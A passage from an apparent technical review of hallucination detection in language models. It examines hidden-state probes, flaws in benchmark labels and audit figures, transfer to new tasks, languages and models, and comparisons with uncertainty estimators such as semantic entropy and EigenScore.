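On HaluBench, the two multi-layer probes scored almost the same. On TruthfulQA, concatenation scored higher for all twelve models, even though it used one layer fewer. This is consistent with how linear probes work, since differences between states contain no information that the concatenated states lack.

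Layer depth mattered more, as Hussain and Kantarcioglu concluded. A probe on a single layer of Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.74 on HaluBench at 20% of the model's depth and 0.90 at 85%, while the full difference probe scored 0.915. Both multi-layer probes used the same responses and labels, so a flaw in the data would probably help both. The comparison is therefore good evidence that subtracting layers doesn't help a linear probe on supplied text, even if the absolute scores are inflated.

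### Who wrote the "live" responses

Only 900 of HaluBench's roughly 15,000 items, those from RAGTruth, contain answers that models wrote freely, although PARALLAX describes the benchmark as freely generated answers that an automated judge labelled. According to Ravi and colleagues, who built HaluBench, about 10,000 items come from HaluEval's question-answering part and another 4,000 from four other question-answering datasets. Half of those 4,000 have the original reference answers, and for the other half GPT-4o changed the reference answer slightly to make it false.

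The success on HaluBench is therefore mostly success on supplied answers. If the sample of 500 was random, about two thirds of it came from the dataset that the paper had discounted as an artefact. This also explains why the text control reaches 0.77 on HaluBench. A difference probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.73 on HaluBench. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe this as transfer within the same type of dataset, although their own classification puts the two in different types. The transfer makes sense if most of the items have the same origin.

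*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does contain freely written responses. It gave each of 2,965 prompts to six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2. None of these is among the twelve models in PARALLAX, so here too every monitored model processed text that another model had written.

A detector can do well on this dataset by recognising which model wrote a response. GPT-4 hallucinated in 406 of its 2,965 responses and Mistral in 1,953. Ranking responses only by the overall hallucination rate of the model that wrote them would give an AUROC of 0.74. The type of task also helps predict hallucination. Annotators found hallucinations in 69% of the business descriptions, which models wrote from structured data, but in only about 30% of the summaries and answers to questions. Using both the model and the task would give an AUROC of 0.84 without any information about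 what the response says.

The near-chance results in PARALLAX are therefore surprising. Its sample seems to leave out the business descriptions, since the paper lists the subject matter as news and questions, but recognising the writer would still give about 0.74 on the other two tasks. Rathmayr and colleagues scored 0.77 to 0.88 within individual RAGTruth tasks, also with models that had not written the responses. The best PARALLAX result, 0.57, looks more like a limit of the set-up, which trained each probe on at most 400 examples, or the result of an error in it, than the ceiling for this kind of data, as Hussain and Kantarcioglu call it.

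The rerun that scored 0.62 on HaluEval is the paper's only clear test of the difference probe on a model's own output, and it covers one model and one dataset.

### Problems in the audit's own figures

PARALLAX also contains figures that disagree with one another:

| Result | In one place | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Range of all methods on RAGTruth | 0.43 to 0.57 | 0.39 to 0.78 |
| Text control on HaluBench | about 0.50 | 0.77 |
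| Difference probe on HaluEval | 0.96 | 0.91 and 0.64 |
| Difference probe on MedHallu | 0.55 | 0.89 and 0.40 |
| Difference probe on HaluBench | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Type of data in TruthfulQA | ready-made answers | live generation |

The difference probe's lowest score on each of these datasets comes from a table that reports transfer between datasets. Its entries for training and testing on the same dataset should match the main results, but they are lower for all six.

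The 0.78 on RAGTruth comes from a probe that measures how much Llama's hidden states vary across ten answers to the same prompt. Either the figure is right and the claim that no method works on RAGTruth is wrong, or the figure is an error that raises doubts about the other results from repeated sampling. According to a note on reproducibility, all generation used a temperature of zero, which makes a model give the same answer every time. With no spread among the ten samples, EigenScore would be the same for every prompt and its AUROC would be 0.5, as the paper reports on four of the six datasets. But the setting can't have applied to everything, because the variance probe would then have scored 0.5 too.

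Some of the methods described as near chance scored well above or below it. HalluShift's 0.31 on HaluBench means its scores are informative but inverted, and reversing them would give 0.69. MIND, HaloScope and a probe trained to predict semantic entropy each reached 0.67 there. Other low scores may be due to the implementation. SAPLMA scored 0.54 on HaluEval in this audit, whereas Aiersilan's probe of the same kind scored 0.998. The prompt format might explain the gap, since Aiersilan's model read one answer at a time.

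The text control has a more basic problem. Its formula compares the hallucinated answer with the reference answer, which gives one number per question, while AUROC requires a score for every response. Comparing each response with the reference would provide those scores, but if the correct response is the reference, its similarity is automatically 1, and any hallucinated answer with different words scores lower. In one HaluEval question, the right answer is "U.S. Highway 60" and the hallucinated answer is "U.S. Highway 70". The control would always rank these correctly because it uses the reference answer. A probe that reads one response at a time would have to judge each answer without that reference, and the highway numbers alone don't show which answer is false.

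A score of 0.98 from such a control shows that hallucinated answers differ from the reference, but not that a detector could recognise them by their wording. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also report that the control explains 81% of the variance in methods' scores on the four datasets with ready-made answers. But the control has only one score per dataset, so it cannot explain differences between methods on the same dataset, which account for most of the variation in their results. The case against HaluEval therefore rests on how it was built and on the fall to 0.62.

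### Labels based on word overlap

Faulty labels can inflate scores even when a model writes its own answers. *The Illusion of Progress* examines a common way of labelling answers automatically, ROUGE-L, which measures how much of an answer's wording matches a reference. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. Precision is the length of this sequence divided by the length of the answer, recall is its length divided by the length of the reference, and the score combines the two:

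ROUGE-L = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Many studies count an answer as hallucinated if its score is below 0.3. For a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, the reference is "1813", and the model answers with a 12-word sentence that names Jane Austen and ends with 1813. Precision is 1/12 and recall is 1, so the score is 0.15 and the answer counts as a hallucination. For another question, about the number of episodes in a television season, the reference is "24 episodes" and the model answers "23 episodes". Precision and recall are both 1/2, so the score is 0.5 and the wrong answer counts as correct.

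With a one-word reference, a correct answer of *n* words scores 2/(*n* + 1), which is below 0.3 when *n* is 6 or more. The labels therefore depend partly on answer length, and any detector that responds to length will agree with them.

The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer about 11,600 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD, without supporting passages. They labelled every answer twice, once with ROUGE-L and once by having GPT-4o-mini compare its meaning with the reference answer. For Mistral on Natural Questions, 7.8% of the answers were correct according to ROUGE-L and 39.0% according to GPT-4o-mini.

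These are the average AUROCs over the three datasets, when the prompt contained no example answers:

| Detector | Llama, word overlap | Llama, judged | Mistral, word overlap | Mistral, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| EigenScore | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Effective rank of hidden states | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
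| Length of the answer | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.64 |

Perplexity measures how improbable an answer is under the model that generated it. Effective rank measures how many directions the answer's hidden states spread over. With word-overlap labels, answer length outperformed every other detector in the table for both models. With judged labels, its score fell to 0.64. The two hidden-state scores also lost much of their apparent accuracy, while semantic entropy changed less.

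The hidden-state scores probably fell because they tracked answer length. EigenScore had a correlation with length of 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, and effective rank had correlations of 0.76 and 0.80. Semantic entropy correlated less strongly, at 0.44 and 0.63.

The paper's most prominent figure is a 45.9% fall in AUROC for perplexity with Mistral on Natural Questions. AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584, which is 31% of the original score, but the paper divides the difference by the lower score. In another test, the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which added no content but raised AUROC on Natural Questions from 0.85 to 0.96 with word-overlap labels.

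Length still helps detect wrong answers when the labels are better, because wrong answers tend to be longer. When the prompt included five example answers, the average length of ten sampled answers from Mistral had an AUROC of 0.71 on judged labels, compared with 0.73 for semantic entropy and 0.69 for EigenScore. For Llama, length had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy and 0.75 for EigenScore. Anyone proposing a new detector for short answers should therefore show that it beats length.

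Bu and colleagues labelled answers by word overlap and reported an AUROC of 0.84 for their layer-based score, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Natural Questions. In *The Illusion of Progress*, length alone scored 0.83 for a Llama model of the same size on questions from the same source. The prompts and thresholds may differ, so this doesn't show that Bu and colleagues' detector measures length, but it does make their result less impressive.

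Labels from a language model judge have problems too. Three people assessed 200 of Mistral's answers, and their labels agreed with GPT-4o-mini's far better than with ROUGE-L's. But the researchers selected answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the study doesn't measure how often GPT-4o-mini is right overall. They also counted refusals as hallucinations, though refusals invent nothing and are easy to detect from their standard phrasing. With example answers in the prompt, Llama declined to answer 692 of the 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, and these refusals made up about 27% of the answers labelled as hallucinations in that setting.

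### Controls a study needs

A fair text-only baseline is trained on individual responses, without access to the reference answer, and then classifies responses to new questions. It could be a simple classifier of word counts or a small model that reads the text. A separate baseline should use only the number of words. Researchers should compute both baselines separately for each kind of task, because a pooled figure can hide a shortcut. Rathmayr and colleagues found that in RAGTruth, length alone scored 0.71 on question answering but close to 0.5 on the other two tasks. Low scores make a length shortcut unlikely, as in Lee and colleagues' study, where length scored at most 0.61. If a dataset has several writers, researchers should also compare responses by the same writer.

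Shuffling only the test set's labels, as Hussain and Kantarcioglu did, gives any detector an average AUROC near 0.5, even one that relies entirely on length. This shows how widely scores vary by chance. A more useful test assigns each question a random label, shared by all its answers, and retrains the detector. A score above 0.5 then means that the detector recognises material from its training set. This test still can't show whether a detector relies on wording, because random labels have no connection with wording.

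Suppose a model answers a hard question ten times and is wrong every time. If eight of the answers are in the training set and two are in the test set, a detector can classify those two correctly just by recognising the question. Splitting the data by question prevents this, because all answers to a question are then in the same set.

When each question has one right and one wrong answer, splitting the pair between the training and test sets can lower a detector's score. If the right answer is in the training set, a detector that recognises the question will label the wrong answer as right. This might explain the variance probe's AUROC of 0.27 on TruthfulQA in PARALLAX. The probe depends on samples from the prompt, so both answers to a question would have the same input and opposite labels. Hussain and Kantarcioglu offer another explanation, that models repeat popular misconceptions confidently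 and so with little variance. But a probe trained on labelled TruthfulQA answers should have learned to treat low variance as a sign of a wrong answer.

People need to check labels on a random sample that includes cases where automatic methods agree. Human labels are imperfect too. RAGTruth's two annotators agreed 91.8% of the time on whether a response contained a hallucination, and a third person reviewed the responses on which they differed considerably. Random errors pull AUROC towards 0.5. If 10% of the responses labelled hallucinated are sound, and 10% of those labelled sound are hallucinated, a perfect detector scores only 0.90. Systematic errors are more dangerous because they can raise a score, as word-overlap labels do when response length is used as the detector. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* found that existing benchmarks lack realistic label errors for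 testing how such errors affect detectors.

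## Tests on new datasets, languages and models

A monitor in use will meet text unlike its training data. That text can be new in five ways:

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Questions | Train on some TriviaQA questions and test on others |
| Task | Train on trivia and test on mathematics |
| Language | Train on English answers and test on Hindi ones |
| Author of the text | Train on answers by Llama and test on answers by GPT-4, with the same model reading both |
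| Monitored model | Train on Llama's hidden states and test on Qwen's |

Most published scores come from tests in which only the questions are new. A high score on such a test is weak evidence that a detector will work in the other four cases, and in practice several things change at once.

### New questions and new tasks

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, an early and broad test, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had four Mistral and Llama 3 models answer questions from ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics and film reviews. They trained linear probes on the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The probes worked well when trained and tested on the same dataset. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, AUROC was 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.92 on mathematics, compared with 0.71 and 0.74 for probes on the last token.

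When probes were trained on one dataset and tested on another, most AUROC scores stayed above 0.5. But they rarely beat a simple measure that needs no training, the lowest raw score the model had given to any token of its answer. The exceptions were pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions. Even these results overstate how well the probes would work as monitors. Orgad and colleagues counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7 on the grounds that the signal was present but reversed, and someone monitoring a new task would not know to reverse the scores.

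In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) investigated why probes transfer better between some datasets than others. They trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's own answers to seven datasets. Probes for three sets of factual questions worked on each other's datasets, while those for biology and mathematics did not transfer well. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and pairs with more similar directions transferred better (a correlation of 0.59). "Orthogonal" overstates this result, because random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so a value of 0.3 would mean that two probes are partly aligned. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) found lower similarities, none above 0.31 in five models.

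Cosine similarity between probes is also a poor guide to transfer. Two probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) have a cosine of −0.92, so they point in nearly opposite directions. But if the first entry of the hidden state has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 0.0001, the second entry hardly affects either score, and the two probes rank responses almost identically.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this by weighting the cosine by the covariance of the test data, which gives 0.995 in the example. On true and false statements and several kinds of lie, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The 98% is less impressive than it looks, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and one of those probes was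 trained on the test domain. That probe is almost always right there, so any probe that correlates with it has to do well. The measure also cannot forecast transfer to an unlabelled domain, since computing it requires a probe trained on labels from that domain.

Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which use only a few entries of the hidden state, and found that most pairs of probes shared less than 15% of these entries. This is weak evidence of separate signals, because when several entries carry the same information, a sparse probe may use any of them. Two probes for the same task could therefore also use different entries.

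Their most useful experiment trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh. It did substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh task, and a more complex design with 16 small networks did no better. A probe trained on all seven came close to the specialised ones. Ying and colleagues similarly found that probes trained on ordinary statements scored only about 0.55 on lies told to please a user, while a probe trained on every domain did well on all of them. They conclude that a general direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it. Both studies found that one probe can cover many tasks if its training data include them, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. The existence of a good direction is little help for a task missing from the training data.

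Cautious thresholds are expensive too. Azizian and colleagues used conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from labelled answers so that the monitor should accept at most a chosen share of wrong ones, here 30%. The guarantee holds only if new questions come from the same source as the labelled ones. On tasks left out of training, the results were:

| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted, average | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Right answers accepted, average |
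|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Conformal | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Conformal, designed for several tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

In a fifth of the tests, the default threshold let through about 69% or more of the wrong answers. The most cautious method usually stayed within the limit, but it rejected three quarters of the right answers.

A small change of wording can reverse a probe's ranking of true and false statements. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on the negated versions was close to 0, meaning they ranked almost every false statement as truer than the true ones. Probes from middle layers didn't have this problem. A developer who chose a layer by its score on affirmative statements could easily have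 picked one that fails on negated ones.

### What confidence measures on unfamiliar questions

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, examined what a trained confidence score responds to as questions become less familiar. They fine-tuned ten models, each with a linear probe on its final layer, to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. Accuracy here means the probability that the original model assigns to the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and they held out whole topics for testing. On these topics, trained confidence had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. Before training, the confidence that the models stated in words had a correlation of 0.04.

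They then compared confidence with output consistency, which is 1 if the model puts all its probability on one option and 0 if it spreads it evenly. If a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, including the right one, its accuracy is 0.01 and its consistency is 0.88.

On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81), and it was far too high on many questions that the model reliably got wrong. On arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their confidence again tracked consistency. Across all test questions, the further a question was from its nearest training questions, the closer confidence was to consistency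 rather than accuracy (a correlation of 0.49).

Arithmetic and medicine differ in more ways than their distance from the training data, and pooling all the questions mixes these differences together. The fine-tuning also changed the hidden states, and the fine-tuned copy could no longer answer questions, so the result may not hold for a probe on an unmodified model. It does fit Orgad and colleagues' finding that a probe moved to a new task rarely beats the model's own token scores. If the result holds more widely, a monitor on unfamiliar questions would still catch many guesses, where the model's answers vary, but would tend to miss errors that the model makes every time.

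### New languages

In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, Singh (2026) tested probes on Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many people in South Asia type. Singh could not obtain natural examples, so made synthetic ones from 2,242 Hindi questions and their supporting passages, aiming to replace 40% of the nouns, verbs and other content words with English translations. Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B answered the Hinglish questions, the Hindi originals and 1,190 English questions.

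Probes trained only on Hindi or only on English reached AUROCs of 0.876 to 0.991 on Hinglish. The Hindi-trained probes did better than the English-trained ones in all six comparisons. That advantage may come from how Singh built the data. Every Hinglish item is an altered copy of a Hindi item in the probe's training set, so the probe is tested on nearly the same questions it was trained on. A fair test would train on some of the Hindi items and test on the Hinglish versions of the others.

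The labels are a bigger problem. Singh counted an answer as faithful if its words overlapped enough with a reference answer. By that measure, Mistral was faithful on 61% of the English questions and on less than 1% of the Hindi and Hinglish ones. Its best transfer score, 0.991, therefore depends on at most 22 faithful Hinglish answers. Moving one of those from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower AUROC by almost 0.05. A correct English answer to a Hindi question could also share no words with the reference and be labelled unfaithful, so a probe could score well by recognising the language of the answer. Another of Mistral's Hindi-trained probes reached 0.94 at layer 2, before the model had written anything, which suggests that simple features of the question predict the label.

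The study gives some reason to think that mixed vocabulary doesn't disrupt the hidden states, but it doesn't show that a warning threshold set in English would still work in Hinglish. Llama's share of answers labelled as hallucinated rose from 14% in English to 76% in Hinglish, and AUROC doesn't reflect such changes. Results varied more in *CrossHallu* (2026), which tests changes of language (including Arabic) and subject area. Its probes on hidden states scored above 95 out of 100 in some settings and below 50 in others.

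### New authors of the text

A change of author might affect a probe less if the probe is trained on an observer model, which reads text that other models wrote. O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, trained probes on an observer model that read a passage followed by a sentence about it. With Gemma-2-9B as the observer, the F1 score was 0.97 to 0.99 on news summaries and 0.75 on short stories whose last sentence contradicts the plot, such as one in which a bald character goes for a haircut. A probe trained on one of the two news datasets lost little accuracy on the other. But this didn't test a change of author, because GPT-4.1 models had written both the faithful and the invented sentences on instruction for both datasets.

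Rathmayr and colleagues tested the idea on answers that models had written in normal use. They used RAGTruth, which has 15,090 responses for training and 2,700 for testing, divided equally among the six models that wrote them. The detector averages the observer's hidden states over the answer's tokens at a layer just past the middle, reduces this average to 512 numbers and applies logistic regression. Its AUROC ranged from 0.879 with Qwen2.5-3B as the observer to 0.894 with Qwen2.5-14B. When the researchers instead asked the same observers whether the answer contained anything unsupported, AUROC was only 0.42 to 0.73, though they tried just one prompt.

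The hidden states also improved a text-based check. LettuceDetect, a classifier that marks unsupported passages, scored 0.864 by itself and 0.924 when averaged with the best hidden-state probe.

The best probe's AUROC was 0.81 on GPT-4's answers, 0.82 on GPT-3.5's and between 0.84 and 0.92 on those of the other four models that wrote answers. The average over the six models was 0.857, lower than the pooled 0.894, because the models hallucinate at very different rates and a probe can raise its pooled AUROC by identifying which model wrote an answer.

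The probe had been trained on answers from all six models, so the researchers also retrained it with one model's answers left out. All six had answered the same prompts, so the test prompts would normally remain in the training set with the other models' answers. In the strictest version, the researchers removed those prompts too. AUROC changed by −0.003 on average, and by between −0.018 and +0.013 for individual models.

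This is the most encouraging transfer result so far, but the held-out authors were not very different from those in the training data. All six authors are models from 2023. Three are Llama 2 models of different sizes and two are GPT models, so when any author except Mistral was held out, the training data still included at least one closely related model.

The threshold transferred less well than the ranking of responses. At the default threshold of 0.5, the best probe's F1 score was 0.76 across all models but about 0.40 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which hallucinated in only about 10% of their responses. An operator who switches to a more reliable model would need to reset the threshold using labelled answers from that model.

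Without further training, the probes scored 0.84 to 0.94 on HaluEval's questions, 0.68 to 0.80 on its dialogues and 0.64 to 0.70 on its summaries. Answer length may have raised the scores on questions, since hallucinated answers tend to be longer in both HaluEval and RAGTruth. Length explains little of the probe's success within RAGTruth, where comparing only answers of similar length lowered its AUROC from 0.894 to 0.881, but it could matter more on HaluEval. Scores fell by 0.10 to 0.17 on HaluEval's summaries, even though RAGTruth also contains summaries.

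### Why two studies disagree about RAGTruth

Hussain and Kantarcioglu reported near-chance results on the same corpus, so one of the two findings needs an explanation. Their set-up for the inter-layer difference probe was different in several ways:

| | Rathmayr and colleagues | Hussain and Kantarcioglu |
|---|---|---|
| Training responses | 15,090 | 400 |
| Test responses | 2,700 | 100 |
| Inputs to the classifier | 512 | 49,164 |
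| Layers | one, just past the middle | four, at 60% to 85% of the depth |
| Tokens | average over the response | average over the response |
| Labels | RAGTruth's human annotations | RAGTruth's human annotations |
| AUROC | 0.88 to 0.89 | 0.47 |

Averaging over tokens can't explain the difference between the two probes, since both do it. SAPLMA may have done worse because it uses only the last token. In Rathmayr and colleagues' tests, reading the second-last token instead of the average lowered performance by 0.10 to 0.12. The choice of layer probably matters less, since even using the final layer lowered performance by only 0.05 to 0.08 in their tests.

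Training size is a more likely explanation. With 5,000 training responses and cross-validation, Rathmayr and colleagues' probes scored 0.73 to 0.80, well below their final results. Limiting the classifier was also important. Without the reduction to 512 numbers, and with the default regularisation, test scores fell to between 0.79 and 0.85 even with all 15,090 responses. Training a probe with 49,164 inputs on 400 examples is much harder.

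The small test set adds noise. With 100 responses, about 31 of them in the smaller class, random guessing gives an AUROC between 0.38 and 0.62 in 95% of tests, so a weak but real signal could easily be mistaken for guessing.

None of this fully explains a fall to chance. On Rathmayr and colleagues' test responses, recognising the author alone gives an AUROC of about 0.72, and 400 examples should be enough to learn some of that. A mismatch between responses and labels would explain the fall. PARALLAX classes RAGTruth as live generation, and if Llama-3.3-70B did write new answers, the human annotations would belong to different text. No detector could then do well except by recognising difficult prompts. The paper does not make clear whose responses it scored. Either way, the larger study shows that hidden states can separate grounded from ungrounded answers in RAGTruth.

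### New monitored models

A probe assigns a weight to each entry of a hidden state, but the same entry can mean different things in different models. For example, model B could be a copy of model A with the first two entries of every hidden state swapped and the model's weights rearranged to match. B would write exactly the same text as A, but if A's first entry indicated hallucination, a probe trained on A would read the wrong entry in B. Separately trained models differ far more than this, because they start from different random weights. Their hidden states can also differ in length, with 2,048 entries in Qwen2.5-3B and 5,120 in Qwen2.5-14B. Alvarez and Baheri's step detector performed at or below chance when they moved it between models, as one would expect without aligning their hidden states.

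Researchers can align two models by having both read the same texts and fitting a matrix *M* that predicts A's hidden states from B's. If *w* is A's probe, its score on the predicted state is

*w* · (*M h*_B) = (*M*ᵀ*w*) · *h*_B

so *M*ᵀ*w* is a probe for B. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) derives this rule. In the swapped example, *M* exchanges the two entries, and the weights (2, 0) become (0, 2). Fitting *M* requires text but no hallucination labels, which is the attraction of the method.

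Moving a probe from one model to another can work for properties other than hallucination. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), a probe moved from a model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model. Hallucination probes face two obstacles. First, Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, found that the compatibility between independently trained models lies in the last one or two layers, whereas hallucination probes often work best in the middle layers. Second, a map between two models' hidden states can be accurate overall and still lose the hallucination signal. In the mean-shift study, the direction that separated hallucinated from factual answers held less than 3% of the variance, so a map could reproduce 97% of the variance and miss that direction. *Train Once,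 Transfer Where?* (2026) likewise concludes that better alignment between models does not mean better probe transfer.

Even if the hidden states of models A and B were perfectly aligned, B might correctly answer questions that A gets wrong. A probe that has learned which subjects A tends to get wrong will then give false alarms on B's correct answers about them. Measuring how often this happens requires labelled answers from B.

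Further training of the same model can also change how well a probe transfers. Ying and colleagues trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and tested them on lies told to please a user, in both base models and the chat versions developed from them. AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The researchers trained new probes for each version, so the drop did not come from reusing old probes. Developers who retrain a probe after a model update would therefore have to repeat the transfer tests as well.

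## Direct comparisons with uncertainty estimates

Developers have to retrain a hidden-state probe for every new model, and often for every new task, whereas most uncertainty estimates need no training. A probe is therefore worth the effort only if it detects hallucinations more accurately than those estimates on the same answers, or detects them earlier or with less computation.

### How the estimates work

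The simplest estimate is sequence probability, the product of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its answer. The uncertainty score is the negative logarithm of that product:

*U* = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the score is 1.02. Every further token adds to the score, so long answers look more uncertain even if the model is equally sure of each token. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this effect and gives the logarithm of perplexity, which is 0.34 in this example.

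Token entropy is the average of −Σ *p* log *p* over the steps of the answer, where each sum includes every token the model could have chosen at that step. Suppose the chosen token has a probability of 0.5. If a single alternative has the other 0.5, the entropy at that step is 0.69. If fifty alternatives have 0.01 each, the entropy is 2.65, although the chosen token contributes the same amount to sequence probability in both cases.

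P(True) uses a second prompt containing the question, the proposed answer, and an instruction to say whether the answer is true or false. The score is the probability the model assigns to the word "True".

Sampling agreement requires several answers to the same question, typically ten, generated with some randomness. One can measure how many words they share, but "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" share few words and mean the same. Semantic entropy therefore groups the answers by meaning. A separate language model checks whether each of two answers implies the other, and if so, they belong to the same group. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, then

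*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

Suppose ten answers split by meaning into groups of 6, 3 and 1. The groups contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, so the semantic entropy is 0.90 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). It would be 2.30 if all ten answers had different meanings, and 0 if they were identical, whether they were all right or all wrong.

Kang and colleagues distinguish scores for a question from scores for a particular answer. Semantic entropy, like EigenScore, scores the question, so it can't rank a right answer above a wrong one to the same question. This probably helps explain why several output-based methods scored near chance in PARALLAX, where the benchmarks supplied the answers.

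### Uncertainty read from hidden states

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, introduced EigenScore, which measures disagreement between sampled answers in latent space instead of in words. It takes the middle-layer hidden state at the last token of each of *K* = 10 answers and subtracts from each vector the average of its own entries. The inner products of these vectors form a *K* × *K* matrix, and the method adds 0.001 to the diagonal so that no eigenvalue is zero. The score is the average logarithm of the eigenvalues:

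*E* = (log *λ*₁ + log *λ*₂ + … + log *λ*_K) / *K*

If two answers have vectors of length 1 that point in the same direction, the eigenvalues are about 2 and 0.001, and the score is −3.1. If the vectors are perpendicular, both eigenvalues are about 1 and the score is 0. Paraphrases with similar hidden states therefore count as agreement, without a second model to compare their meanings.

On two early LLaMA models and OPT-6.7B, EigenScore beat perplexity and word overlap between sampled answers on CoQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions. Perplexity did best on TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long. In *The Illusion of Progress*, EigenScore correlated strongly with answer length. Some of its lead may therefore come from length, because Chen and colleagues labelled answers partly by word overlap with a reference.

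They also tried to address cases where the model gives the same wrong answer in every sample. While the model generates its samples, their method clips unusually large and small entries of the hidden states in the second-to-last layer. They reasoned that extreme values make the model overconfident, so clipping them should make its wrong answers vary more.

Semantic entropy probes avoid sampling at run time. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) had models answer questions from four datasets, stored one hidden state per answer, and sampled ten more answers to each question to compute semantic entropy. They split the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups and trained a logistic regression to predict the group from the hidden state. Training does not require knowing which answers are right.

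The probes predicted high semantic entropy with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95. They did only slightly worse when applied to the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. Some of the highest scores came from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset with many yes-or-no questions. Answers to these questions have few possible meanings and therefore low entropy, so a probe can do well by recognising the type of question. A stronger test gave the model TriviaQA questions along with a passage containing the answer. With the passage, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it had not been trained on questions with passages.

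Kossen and colleagues then used the same probes to detect wrong answers. On familiar tasks, they performed about as well as probes trained on correctness. On tasks left out of training, their AUROC was 8 to 11 points higher for short answers and 2 to 6 points higher for full sentences. One explanation is that correctness probes learn which subjects the model is bad at, and this doesn't carry over to other datasets. Calculating the entropy from ten sampled answers still worked better than predicting it with a probe. *SEReDeEP* (2025), which builds these probes into a detector for answers based on retrieved documents, reports a loss of about 10% from predicting the entropy instead. Semantic entropy probes also learn to give low scores to questions that the model always answers with the same mistake, because the entropy they are trained to predict is zero for those questions.

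### Forty-six estimators on four tasks

Agnimo and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing Mistral-7B and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on four tasks. One was RAGTruth, which has human labels. The other three came from HalluLens, with Llama-3.1-70B judging the answers: short questions about Wikipedia pages, long answers about Wikipedia topics, and questions about things that don't exist, where the model should reject the premise. Each combination of task and model had about 2,000 test answers, and methods that need a reference set could use another 1,000 questions.

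Besides the estimates above, four others matter for the results:

- Claim-conditioned probability ignores uncertainty about wording. At each token, it looks at the ten likeliest choices and keeps those that agree with or contradict the first one. If "1961" has a probability of 0.5, "1962" has 0.3 and "early" has 0.2, the token's score is 0.5/0.8 = 0.63. The method multiplies these scores over the answer.
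- CocoaMSP multiplies the sequence-probability score by the average difference in meaning between samples.
- LUQ measures how strongly the sampled answers imply rather than contradict one another.
- AttentionScore sums the negative logarithms of the attention that each token pays to itself in the middle layer.

These are the AUROCs, averaged over the three models:

| Method | RAGTruth | Short answers | Long answers | Nonexistent things |
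|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Token entropy | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| P(True) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| LUQ | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| CocoaMSP | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| AttentionScore | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
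| EigenScore | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
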